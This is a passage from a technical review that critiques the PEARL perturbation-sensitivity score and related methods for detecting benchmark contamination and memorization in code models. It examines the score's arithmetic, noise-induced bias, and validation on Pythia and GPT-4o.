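Losing requirements or names makes a variant harder, which inflates the score. Training on a reworded equivalent of the item lowers the score, because it helps with the variant too. Spiesberger and colleagues call this exposure soft contamination. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the benchmark's. In one of their examples, two programs flatten a nested list, one with a loop and the other by calling itself repeatedly.

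The researchers searched a random 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each benchmark problem, they took the training texts with the highest cosine similarity and had a language model judge whether they were semantic duplicates. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to compare with the model's judgments. The model accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs they had labelled as different, but it missed many duplicates in which the training text covered the test problem only as part of something broader. The duplicate counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

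Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Codeforces is a programming competition site that also supplies problems to CodeContests, one of the 19 benchmarks in the study of code models. The most effective of the usual filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, a search for matching stretches of 50 characters, caught only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

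They then trained OLMo 3 7B further on half of MBPP to measure the effect. Exact copies raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the problems in that half and to 48.8% on the rest. Semantic duplicates raised it to 55.1% and 53.6%, respectively. (The previous section swapped two of these gains. Exact copies added about 2 points on the other half, not 9, and semantic duplicates added about 9 points on the trained half, not 2.) Training on texts that were only similar brought accuracy to 48.8%, a change within the margin of error.

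Training on a reworded version of a problem thus helped about half as much as training on the problem itself. Most of that improvement also appeared on problems without duplicates, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have become better at short Python exercises in general, rather than remembering particular ones. Such a gain would improve performance on both the original and the variant, so it would not show up in a sensitivity score.

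Djiré and colleagues did not study OLMo 3, whose training data is more recent than that of their eight models. But MBPP consists of basic exercises that programmers have written up many times, so those models have very likely seen equivalents. Although the random names in a renamed program are almost certainly new to the model, it may still recall the program from its familiar structure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes evidence that models piece memories together from partly overlapping texts.

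### Changes too weak to disturb recall

A model may also reproduce a memorized answer despite the change, which would give the item a low score. Djiré and colleagues use only one kind of change to code, and they acknowledge that it may not exceed a model's tolerance of noise for some memorized items. They also suggest that training on very many copies of an item could make a model more tolerant of noise around it.

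The paper cites *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled the letters within every word of recent news sentences and asked models to restore them. GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to recover the original text by about 95%. When answering questions about scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of its original performance. The news was too recent for GPT-4 to have memorized it, so the model must have worked out the words from their letters and context.

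Other models of that time did much worse with fully scrambled text, but many models now tolerate ordinary noise. *perturber* (2026) measures the effect of several small changes to the 1,172 science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, and extra spaces by 0.34.

These results apply more directly to PEARL's bit flips than to renaming. A scrambled or misspelled word still contains most of the information needed to restore it, while `hmt` contains no information about `discount`. But a renamed program still keeps the order of the operations, the numbers, the calls to other functions and often the function's own name. A model that has memorized a well-known sorting routine could recognize it from these alone, so even level 5 may be too weak for such a program.

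An experiment on code suggests that this is most likely to happen with short programs. *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference* describes a test of whether a model saw a code file in training, which compares the file with altered copies. One version of the test swaps tokens at random, which often breaks the code, and the other makes only changes that keep the code valid. The second version worked better on large and complex files but worse on small ones, partly because it changed them too little. Many benchmark problems call for a function of only a few lines, with few variables to rename.

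Stronger changes would bring back the problems of lost requirements and lost names, and no single strength suits every model. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), the same kind of random change to prompts lowered accuracy, relative to that on unaltered prompts, by about 7% for GPT-5-nano and 36% for Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. If tolerance for such changes varies as much among code models, it could distort comparisons of their sensitivity scores.

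## How the sensitivity score is calculated

Djiré and colleagues calculate the sensitivity score, the largest fall between neighbouring levels, for every item and every model with a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. They take the original input as level 0 and its five variants as levels 1 to 5.
2. They put each of the six inputs into the same prompt and collect three answers from the model.
3. They grade the answers and average the three grades, which gives one mean per level, m₀ to m₅.
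4. They subtract each mean from the one before it. This gives five differences, and a positive difference is a fall in performance.
5. They keep the largest difference.

In symbols:

sensitivity = max(m₀ − m₁, m₁ − m₂, m₂ − m₃, m₃ − m₄, m₄ − m₅)

The final sensitivity score for a problem is the average over three runs of this procedure. Each final score therefore requires 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 answers, and the 164 problems of HumanEval alone require 8,856 answers from each model.

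The score uses repeated answers because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. Djiré and colleagues limit this randomness by setting the temperature to 0.3. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable token, and at 0.3, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two candidate tokens become 79% and 21%. They also report a "top_k" of 0.5, but top-k is the number of most probable tokens that the model may choose from, so it should be a whole number. They may have meant top-p, which restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given share. With a top-p of 0.5, the model would always take the most probable token when it has at least half the probability, so the three answers would usually be almost identical. If the software ignored the setting, only the temperature limited the variation.

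### Checking the arithmetic on PEARL's figures

The PEARL paper gives the level means of individual items, so readers can redo its calculations. PEARL uses the same score, but with bit flips as the perturbation and ten answers per level. In the test below, Djiré and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o complete Python code from HumanEval and from LBPP (Less Basic Python Programming), a collection published after GPT-4o's release. They graded each completion by its resemblance to the real continuation. Of 400 items of code and text, they list the 27 with scores high enough to count as memorized under their strictest threshold. Seven of those are:

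| Item | m₀ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | m₅ | Largest fall | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval/23 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HumanEval/7 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval/80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval/75 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| HumanEval/13 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
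| LBPP/17 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| LBPP/58 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

HumanEval/23 behaves as the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis predicts for a memorized item. GPT-4o's completion is close to the original at level 0 and still fairly close at level 1, but much less similar from level 2 onward. The five differences in similarity between successive levels are 0.19, 0.46, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.13. The sensitivity score is the largest of these, the drop of 0.46 from level 1 to level 2.

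### Where the formula and the procedure differ

Both papers print a formula for the score that does not quite match what the researchers did. In the formula, each level mean is an average *distance* between the model's answers and a reference answer. A distance grows as answers get worse, so subtracting the next level's distance from the current one gives a positive number when the model improves. PEARL's measure for completions, normalized compression distance, is a distance in this sense:

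NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If an answer compresses to 200 bytes, the reference to 250 and the two together to 280, the distance is (280 − 200) / 250 = 0.32. The distance is close to 0 for near-identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

The means in the table are presumably similarities, calculated as 1 minus the distance. They cannot be distances, because they drop as the input gets more garbled, and GPT-4o's completions surely did not get closer to the original as its input got worse. The choice greatly affects the score. With true distances, HumanEval/23 would go from 0.13 up to 0.92, and the formula would give 0.02, the size of its one slight improvement. Algorithm 1 avoids the problem because it subtracts the results of a function called "Perf", for performance.

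The formula also starts from the wrong level. Both papers number the unaltered input 0, but the formula's index begins at 1, so its first difference is m₁ − m₂. This omits the comparison between the original and the mildest variant, which is odd for a method about small perturbations. Algorithm 1 starts at 0, and PEARL's results show that its scores do too. HumanEval/7 falls from 0.66 to 0.24 at the first step and by no more than 0.05 at any later step, and its printed score is 0.42, the size of the first fall. The first step has the largest fall in 11 of the 27 listed items.

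Two of the 27 printed scores also differ from the largest fall by more than rounding would explain. For HumanEval/13, the largest fall is 0.46, from level 3 to level 4, but the printed score is 0.53, which is close to the largest rise, from 0.24 to 0.76. For LBPP/58, the largest fall is 0.25 and the largest rise is 0.30, but the printed score is 0.29. The other 25 scores match the largest fall to within 0.01, and all 27 match the largest change in either direction to within 0.01. The most likely explanation is that PEARL's program took the absolute value of each difference before picking the largest.

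If so, PEARL's scores can count an improvement as evidence of memorization. For example, GPT-4o did nearly twice as well on LBPP/58 after the first bit flips as before them, and the item was listed as memorized. A score of 0.25 would have kept it below the threshold of 0.29. Algorithm 1 has no absolute value, so the scores for the code models should not have this fault if the program follows the algorithm.

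The reference answer also depends on the task. For a completion task, it is the real continuation of the text. If a task has no such answer, PEARL uses the model's own response to the unaltered input. In that case, m₀ measures how consistently the model repeats itself, and a drop from m₀ means that its answers changed, though not necessarily for the worse. A model that gives the same wrong summary every time would start near the top of the scale.

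### The steepest step and the total loss

Taking the largest single fall follows from the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis. It also means that a model can lose most of its performance and still get a low score. Consider two invented items:

| | m₀ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | m₅ | Total loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
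| Single drop | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By level 5, the model has almost stopped solving the first item and still solves the second item half the time, yet the second item's score is more than twice as high. The five differences always add up to the total loss, so the largest is at least a fifth of it, and the steady decline gives exactly that minimum. The total loss is a better measure of whether a model copes with reworded problems, because the sensitivity score can be low even when performance collapses over several steps.

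Because the levels are unevenly spaced, the same underlying decline could produce a score of 0.15 with one set of variants and 0.40 with another. Dividing each fall by the cosine distance between the two inputs doesn't correct for this, because cosine distance doesn't measure how much harder the input has become.

The score also doesn't show the perturbation level at which performance fell. HumanEval/7 and HumanEval/80 both score 0.42, but GPT-4o's performance on HumanEval/7 fell at the first change, while on HumanEval/80 it was unaffected through level 2 and failed at level 3. Only HumanEval/7 fits a strong reading of the hypothesis, in which memory breaks at the slightest change. But a well-rehearsed memory might survive two levels before breaking. In PEARL's own illustration, which uses a passage of Shakespeare, the abrupt drop comes only once the perturbation passes 2%. Without agreement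 on where memory should break, both patterns count equally.

Rebounds are a more serious problem. On LBPP/17, performance halves at level 1, more than recovers at level 2, and then drops from 0.51 to 0.18. That last drop sets the sensitivity score, although the total loss is only 0.17. A drop that exists only because the model had just done unusually well is poor evidence that the model depended on the exact wording of the original. On HumanEval/75, the sensitivity score of 0.30 is larger than the clean score of 0.29, so performance must have risen above its starting point before the drop. In 8 of the 27 listed items, the largest drop comes right after a rise of 0.14 or more.

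Measuring each fall from the original, or from the lowest mean so far, would remove most of these cases. Under the second rule, a fall counts only if it takes performance below every earlier level. LBPP/17 would then score 0.19, its drop at the first step, instead of 0.33, while HumanEval/23 would still score 0.46.

### Models that fail throughout

Grades cannot be negative, so the mean grade cannot drop by more than its value before the drop. If a model's mean grade is 0.05 or less at every perturbation level, its sensitivity score cannot exceed 0.05, no matter how much it has memorized or how badly it handles rewording. Djiré and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign of robust generalization, but a model that fails completely also has low sensitivity.

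The limit affects comparisons well before a model fails completely. Suppose one model falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the problem is reworded, and another falls from 0.10 to 0. The second model looks more robust because its sensitivity score is 0.10 rather than 0.20, even though it lost all its successes and the first kept three quarters of them. Strong models can drop by more because they start higher, and the same is true of all models on easy benchmarks.

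Dividing the fall by the clean score would give 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. That ratio is unreliable when the clean score is small. If a model passes one of its three attempts at the original by luck and fails all the others, including those at the perturbed version, the ratio is 100% because of a single answer. Publishing the clean score next to the sensitivity score is safer, and Djiré and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity alongside ordinary performance. Readers could then set aside the items that the model never solved.

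### How noise becomes sensitivity

Suppose rewording has no effect on a model, so its true performance is the same at all six levels. The measured means will still differ a little by chance. Some of the five differences will be positive and others negative. Over many items each difference will average zero, but the score will not, because the procedure always picks the largest difference.

This bias is well known in statistics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that when someone tests several times and reports only the best result, the best of two or more independent noisy estimates is, on average, higher than a typical one. The differences in the sensitivity score are not independent, since neighbouring ones share a level, but the conclusion still holds. The largest of the five differences is never smaller than any one of them, so its average cannot be lower than theirs, and it is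 higher unless the same difference is always the largest.

The size of the bias depends on the size of the noise. Suppose the mean at each level has independent, roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

- The difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141.
- The largest of five independent normal values lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above their mean.
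- Multiplying the two gives an expected score of about 0.16.

Neighbouring differences share a level, which pushes this figure up. If a level happens to be high, the fall into it is small and the fall out of it is large. Neighbouring differences therefore tend to have opposite signs, and the largest difference tends to be larger than it would be among independent values. A model unaffected by the perturbation would thus have an average score of at least 0.16 and, by a general bound quoted in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), at most about 0.28.

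A standard deviation of 0.1 is modest if the grade is a simple pass or fail. Three attempts at a problem give a mean of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so one unlucky attempt moves a level by a third of the scale. With three independent attempts per level and no effect of perturbation, the expected scores work out as follows:

| Chance of passing, the same at every level | Expected sensitivity score |
|---|---|
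| 0% or 100% | 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.51 |

Djiré and colleagues describe scores under 0.4 as relatively low, but a problem that a model solves half the time would score above 0.4 on average even if the model had not memorized it and was not sensitive to changes in the input.

Running the procedure three times and averaging the scores does not reduce this overestimate, because each run has the same expected score, 0.51 in the last row. Averaging only makes the score more stable around a value that is too high. Pooling the nine answers at each level first and taking the largest difference once would be better. This would lower the expected score in the last row to about 0.3 with no extra computation.

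### How much noise there is

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how often models are in the troublesome middle range. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, they gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times each, mostly at the same temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Most items would therefore contribute little noise to a sensitivity score. If noise alone gave the remaining fifth an expected score of 0.5, those items would raise a benchmark's average by 0.10 and supply most of its high scores.

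Zhou and colleagues also found that endless repetition would narrow the confidence interval of a typical model's benchmark score by only 14%. Random variation between answers can still distort the sensitivity score. In an ordinary benchmark score, lucky and unlucky answers cancel out across the problems. The sensitivity score takes a maximum within each item before averaging across items, so random variation tends to raise it, and the averaging doesn't remove that bias.

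Variation between a model's answers to the same question matters more when the results being compared come from the same problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on identical questions, the noise from varying answers was usually larger. For two typical models on HumanEval, averaging many answers per question cut the standard error of the difference from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2. Neighbouring levels of perturbation resemble such a pair because the problem stays the same and only its wording or names change, so averaging more answers per level should also make comparisons between levels less noisy.

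Lowering the temperature further would not remove the variation entirely. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), models named the faulty lines in each program 13 times at temperature 0. On Defects4J, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave at least two different sets of lines for 87% of the bugs, and nearly five different sets per bug on average. A smaller version of that model is among the eight in the study by Djiré and colleagues. These figures overstate the noise in a score, because different answers can earn the same grade.

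Noise also comes from the variants themselves. A paraphrase may be clumsy, or a flipped bit may hit an operator, making that variant harder than the one at the next level. PEARL's figures show strong signs of this on HumanEval/27, where the first four means are 0.56, 0.19, 0.72 and 0.19. Each mean averages ten answers graded between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.16, and that of the difference between two means cannot exceed 0.22. Even in that worst case, a rise of 0.53 would rarely occur by chance. The level 1 variant was probably harder for GPT-4o than the level 2 variant, although it had fewer changes. The listed items are the ones with the highest scores, so erratic series are bound to be more common among them than among all 400.

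More answers per level cannot reduce this kind of noise. The three repetitions in the study of code models probably don't reduce it either, because Djiré and colleagues designed their perturbations to be deterministic, which suggests that every repetition uses the same five variants. If the level 3 paraphrase of a problem left out a requirement, that requirement would be missing from all three repetitions.

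Significance tests don't protect against the bias either, because noisier results on one benchmark produce a systematic difference in scores. If a model solves many problems in one benchmark about half the time, but nearly always solves or nearly always fails those in another, its sensitivity scores will be higher on the first. With enough problems, that difference will be significant under the Mann-Whitney test.

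Noise also narrows the gap between memorized and other items, because it raises low scores and leaves high ones about the same. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that the upward bias is especially large when the true values are nearly equal, which for the sensitivity score means that performance does not fall suddenly at any level. When performance truly drops by 0.8 in one step, that step is almost always the largest, so noise barely changes the score.

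### Ways to correct for it

An auditor can correct an item's score by subtracting the score it gets when nothing changes. To find this baseline, the auditor gives the model the unaltered input at all six "levels", calculates the score as usual, repeats this several times and takes the average. If an item scores 0.45 and its baseline is 0.29, this leaves 0.16 to explain.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a similar idea for a single altered input. They collect equal numbers of answers to the original and altered inputs. They then compare the similarities between the two groups with the similarities among the answers to the original, which show how much the model varies by itself. To test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them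 into two random groups and recalculate the difference. If the alteration had no effect, the real grouping should give a result typical of the random ones.

Their test would need adapting because it detects changes in meaning, and a changed answer may be just as good as the old one. An auditor could repeatedly shuffle an item's 54 grades among the six levels, recalculate the largest fall each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. This requires no further answers from the model. It estimates how likely a fall at least that large would be by chance, but it doesn't correct the size of the fall.

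Subtracting a baseline from the score does not always give the true size of the fall. Suppose a model always solves the original and solves each variant half the time. The true steepest fall is 0.50, but with three pass-or-fail answers per level, the expected score is 0.64. The baseline is zero because the model never fails the original, so subtracting it removes none of the 0.14 excess. When the fall is large and noise adds almost nothing to the score, subtracting a baseline makes the score too low.

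Splitting the answers avoids the need for a baseline. An auditor could use one repetition to find the steepest step and the other two to measure the fall at that step. Luck in the first repetition then doesn't affect the measurement, and if perturbation has no effect, the result averages zero. However, the first repetition sometimes picks the wrong step, which biases the result downward. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* shows that the downward bias of such estimators can be larger than the upward bias of simply taking the maximum.

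All of these corrections address variation between answers, but not the quirks of individual variants. Correcting for those quirks would require using five new variants in each repetition and averaging the level means over the repetitions before finding the largest fall. This would reduce the effect of a clumsy paraphrase or an unlucky choice of names, but it could also hide a real sudden fall. If a model stops recalling an item at level 2 with one set of variants and at level 4 with another, the averaged means decline in two smaller steps, and an item with a sudden fall in every repetition looks like one with a gradual decline.

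## Tests on known training data and the weight of a score as evidence

A high sensitivity score, even one measured without noise, is evidence of memorization only if memorized items get high scores more often than other items do. Testing this requires a model with known training data. Djiré and colleagues ran such a test for the PEARL paper, using small language models and ordinary text, but did not repeat it for the eight code models.

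### The hypothesis and the works cited for it

In the PEARL paper, Djiré and colleagues state the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which is that if a model has memorized an item, its performance on a given task will be highly sensitive to small changes in the input. They cite two works for the hypothesis in the study of code models. To infer memorization from a sharp fall in performance, an auditor also needs such falls to be rare on items the model has not memorized.

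Feldman and Zhang's study of image classifiers measured memorization by leaving images out of training, and never perturbed an input. If anything, their results count against the hypothesis that a small change to a memorized input removes the benefit of having memorized it. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, they identified memorized training images that helped classifiers label particular test images. When those training images were left out, accuracy on the test images they had helped with fell from 72% to 45%. Each training image usually looked like the test image it helped with, and the pairs with the strongest effect were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorizing an image therefore helped with close variants of it. Labelling pictures is too different from writing code for this result to refute the hypothesis, but the result doesn't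 support it either.

The other work, *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025), does perturb inputs. It used language models to reword the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and left the answer options unchanged. One set of rewordings reduced the number of correct answers by about 2% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 22 of 27 open models. However, the researchers did not know which questions any model had trained on, so they could not compare memorized questions with others. They were also looking for something broader than memorization, a reliance on the usual form of a benchmark's questions, which they say can arise "even without memorizing the exact content".

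In one example from Cohen-Inger and colleagues, Qwen3-14B identified which option is "NOT a characteristic of bacteria" but failed when the question asked which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". They suggest that the model relied on the word "NOT" as a cue. It may also have failed because the second wording is harder to read. Neither explanation requires the model to have memorized the question.

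The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on PEARL's own results, some of which are only illustrations. For instance, Amazon's Nova Lite model could not continue a garbled passage from *Harry Potter* but could continue a garbled Wikipedia passage about Albert Einstein. The model had very probably trained on both texts, so at best this example separates memorized text from training text that the model did not memorize.

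### The test on Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Djiré and colleagues drew 1,000 random texts of at least 300 tokens from the Pile and trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model further on them, many times over, to force it to memorize them. As unseen material they used 1,000 texts from RefinedWeb, a separate collection of web pages. They gave the model the first part of each text, with a growing number of flipped bits, and had it generate a continuation.

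PEARL flags an item as memorized if its sensitivity score exceeds a threshold. Djiré and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 because only 4% of the RefinedWeb texts scored higher. After ten passes over the Pile texts, PEARL flagged more than 20% of them and about 2% of the RefinedWeb texts. With a threshold of 0.4, PEARL raised no false alarms but flagged fewer Pile texts. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the 4% and 2% false-positive rates, so the true rate is best treated as somewhere between them.

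The change over time is more convincing than the final figures. As the extra training went on, PEARL flagged more and more of the Pile texts but still few of the RefinedWeb texts. The Pile texts did not change, so their style or subject cannot explain the rise. The extra training also did not simply make the model more fragile, since that would have affected the RefinedWeb texts as well.

A detection rate of 20% seems low for texts the model was trained on at least ten times. Either the model memorized only some of these texts, or PEARL missed most of the ones it memorized. Djiré and colleagues did not separately check how many the model could recite, so the share of memorized texts that PEARL detects could be much higher than 20%.

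They also repeated the experiment with larger versions of Pythia and counted the flagged texts at three thresholds:

| Model | Threshold 0.16 | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 265 | 110 | 32 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 349 | 171 | 57 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 449 | 259 | 110 |

The increase fits earlier findings that larger models memorize more. But larger models also continue unaltered text better in general, so their performance can fall further when the text is altered. The smallest model's count of 110 is also puzzling. If the counts are again out of 1,000 texts, that is 11%, about half the rate in the main test. Fewer rounds of extra training could explain the difference, but Djiré and colleagues don't discuss it.

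Finally, they compared PEARL with adversarial compression, an earlier method that counts a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it. Searching for such a prompt requires access to the model's parameters. On 100 famous quotations, PEARL flagged 16, adversarial compression flagged 15, and eight were flagged by both. Two unrelated methods would share two or three by chance, so this overlap suggests that both detect something real. They disagreed on 15 others, and there is no record of which quotations Pythia had memorized. If adversarial compression were always right, PEARL would have caught 53% of the memorized quotations and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

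### From error rates to odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a flag should change an auditor's mind. The odds that an item is memorized, after seeing the result, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a flag, this is the share of memorized items that PEARL flags divided by the share of other items that it flags. Assume for now that Pythia memorized all 1,000 Pile texts:

flag: 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

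no flag: 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82

A flag is fairly strong evidence, raising an auditor's probability from 50% to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence because it only lowers the probability from 50% to 45%.

The result also depends on how common memorization is. Suppose a model has memorized 100 of 1,000 items. PEARL flags 20 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900, so only 20 of its 38 flags, or 53%, are correct. Among the 962 items without a flag, 80, or 8%, are memorized, which is only slightly below the 10% rate among all 1,000 items.

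| Probability beforehand | After a flag (2% false positives) | After a flag (4% false positives) | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 83% | 45% |
| 10% | 53% | 36% | 8% |

The factor of 10 is uncertain. If PEARL flagged 200 Pile texts and 20 RefinedWeb texts, the ratio could be between about 6 and 16 from sampling error alone. With the 11% from the comparison of model sizes, the ratio would be 5.5.

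The assumption that Pythia memorized every text matters even more for items without a flag. If it memorized only a quarter of them, PEARL must have flagged 74% of the memorized texts to reach an overall rate of 20%, and the two factors become 37 and 0.27. From even odds, the absence of a flag would then lower the probability of memorization to 21% rather than 45%. How much a low score counts against memorization thus depends on the share of texts Pythia memorized, which nobody measured.

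### The GPT-4o cases

Djiré and colleagues next applied PEARL to GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, using 100 items from each of several sources. OpenAI has not published the training data, so they chose thresholds that flagged few problems from LBPP, the Python collection that appeared after GPT-4o's release. The numbers of flagged items were:

| Source | Threshold 0.14 | Threshold 0.24 | Threshold 0.29 |
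|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| The Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| *New York Times* | 5 | 1 | 0 |

At the strictest threshold, PEARL also flagged two LBPP problems. The ratio of 23 to 2 is close to the factor of 10 found with Pythia, and GPT-4o very likely memorized some of HumanEval, which had been public for years. But LBPP's problems are harder by design, so GPT-4o probably reproduced their solutions less closely even without bit flips. Its performance would then have less room to fall, and false alarms would look rarer than they would be on easier problems.

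The result for the Bible depends almost entirely on the threshold, since raising it from 0.14 to 0.24 reduces the count from 42 to 3. Python problems are also a strange basis for choosing a threshold for scripture or newspaper articles.

The one newspaper item above 0.24 is probably a false alarm. It is a page of video headlines, including one about the April 2024 fire at Copenhagen's old stock exchange. GPT-4o came out the following month, so it is unlikely to have trained on the page. Many of the headlines appear twice in a row, so a model could continue the page partly by copying, and bit flips may disrupt the copying.

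Djiré and colleagues then had GPT-4o summarize the same items instead of continuing them, with new thresholds based on LBPP. Only six of the items that PEARL had flagged before still exceeded the threshold, although GPT-4o's memory of them had not changed. The researchers attribute this to the input usually containing everything needed for a summary, so that flipping a few bits does little harm. On this account, a low score means that the model did not need its memory for the task, which is useful when interpreting a benchmark result, but not that it has no memory of the item or never trained on it.

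PEARL's error rates therefore apply only to the task that produced them. PEARL's tests include only one of the five tasks in the study of code models: summarization, the one where most of the flags disappeared.

### Seen and unseen texts that differ in kind

The Pile contains books, scientific papers and program code as well as web pages, whereas RefinedWeb contains only web pages. This difference could explain some of the gap between 20% and 2%, because garbled code or formulas may disrupt a model more than garbled prose does.

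Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, describe a simple check for this problem. They train a classifier to tell the seen texts from the unseen ones using only the texts. If it succeeds, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to the language model's memory. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the two sets came from different corpora, the classifier's AUC reached 0.95. When they randomly divided a single corpus and trained the language model on one half, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.54. PEARL's test used different corpora and included no such check. The rise in flags during the extra training partly makes up for this, because that comparison uses the same texts throughout.

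Mismatches between seen and unseen texts have made other detection methods look much better than they are. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. The seen and unseen texts were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68. When the texts were deliberately mismatched, the AUC of some methods changed by up to 0.42. PEARL was not among the 18, but the experiment shows how much the choice of comparison texts can change a result.

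The same thing happens with real benchmarks. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods based on token probabilities on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether a suspect set of texts is more familiar to a model than a set it has not seen. With closely matched parts of the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases.

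The method did worse when the researchers used a benchmark's test questions as the unseen set for comparison with its training questions. It wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 they tried had been trained on MMLU and on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the training and test questions in each benchmark differ in difficulty or style.

The benchmark version of memorization advantage relies on a significant difference between two code benchmarks. Two separate benchmarks differ far more than two parts of the same benchmark do, so if a difference in style within MMLU is enough to cause false alarms, a significant difference between two code benchmarks is weak evidence of exposure by itself.

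### Ordinary exposure and other perturbations

Djiré and colleagues chose a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, so that they could attribute any memorization to a single occurrence of a text. The repeated extra training defeats that purpose. It also came right before the test, whereas a benchmark item in a real training corpus may appear only once or a few times, followed by a large amount of other text. Bordt and colleagues found that such later training can erase the memory. PEARL would therefore probably flag fewer than 20% of items after ordinary exposure. If it flagged 4% of them and 2% of unseen items, a flag would only double the odds that an item was in the training data.

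The form in which an item appeared in training also matters. Shihab and colleagues trained the small model Pythia-160m further on text containing 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, with up to four copies of each. They used token probabilities to measure how much more familiar these questions were to the model than other SQuAD questions, then subtracted the same gap in a model trained without the 200 questions. The standardized effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with scrambled word order. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. A benchmark item that appeared in training only as a paraphrase would thus be harder to detect, even for an auditor with access to token probabilities.

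PEARL's error rates were measured with bit flips. The study of code models used paraphrases and renamed variables instead, and nobody has tested these on items with known exposure. Renaming in particular can make a program harder for any model to understand, as Shen and colleagues showed, so its false-positive rate could be well above 4%. If renaming caused a sharp fall in performance on 25% of memorized programs and 15% of others, a flag would multiply the odds of memorization by only 1.7, raising an auditor's estimate of the probability from 50% to 63%.

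Djiré and colleagues suggest that training on very many copies of an item could make a model tolerant of noise around it. If so, low scores would be even weaker evidence, because the lowest could belong both to items the model never memorized and to those it memorized best. PEARL's own test shows no sign of this, since more passes over the Pile texts led to more flags. But the test reports results only up to ten passes, and a famous programming problem may have hundreds of copies in a training corpus.

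### How benchmark size limits detection

A result for a whole benchmark can be much stronger evidence than one for a single item. If PEARL's rates applied to HumanEval, it would flag about 33 of the 164 problems for a model that had memorized them all, and about three for a model that had memorized none. Those counts are easy to tell apart, but detection becomes difficult when a model has memorized only some of the problems.

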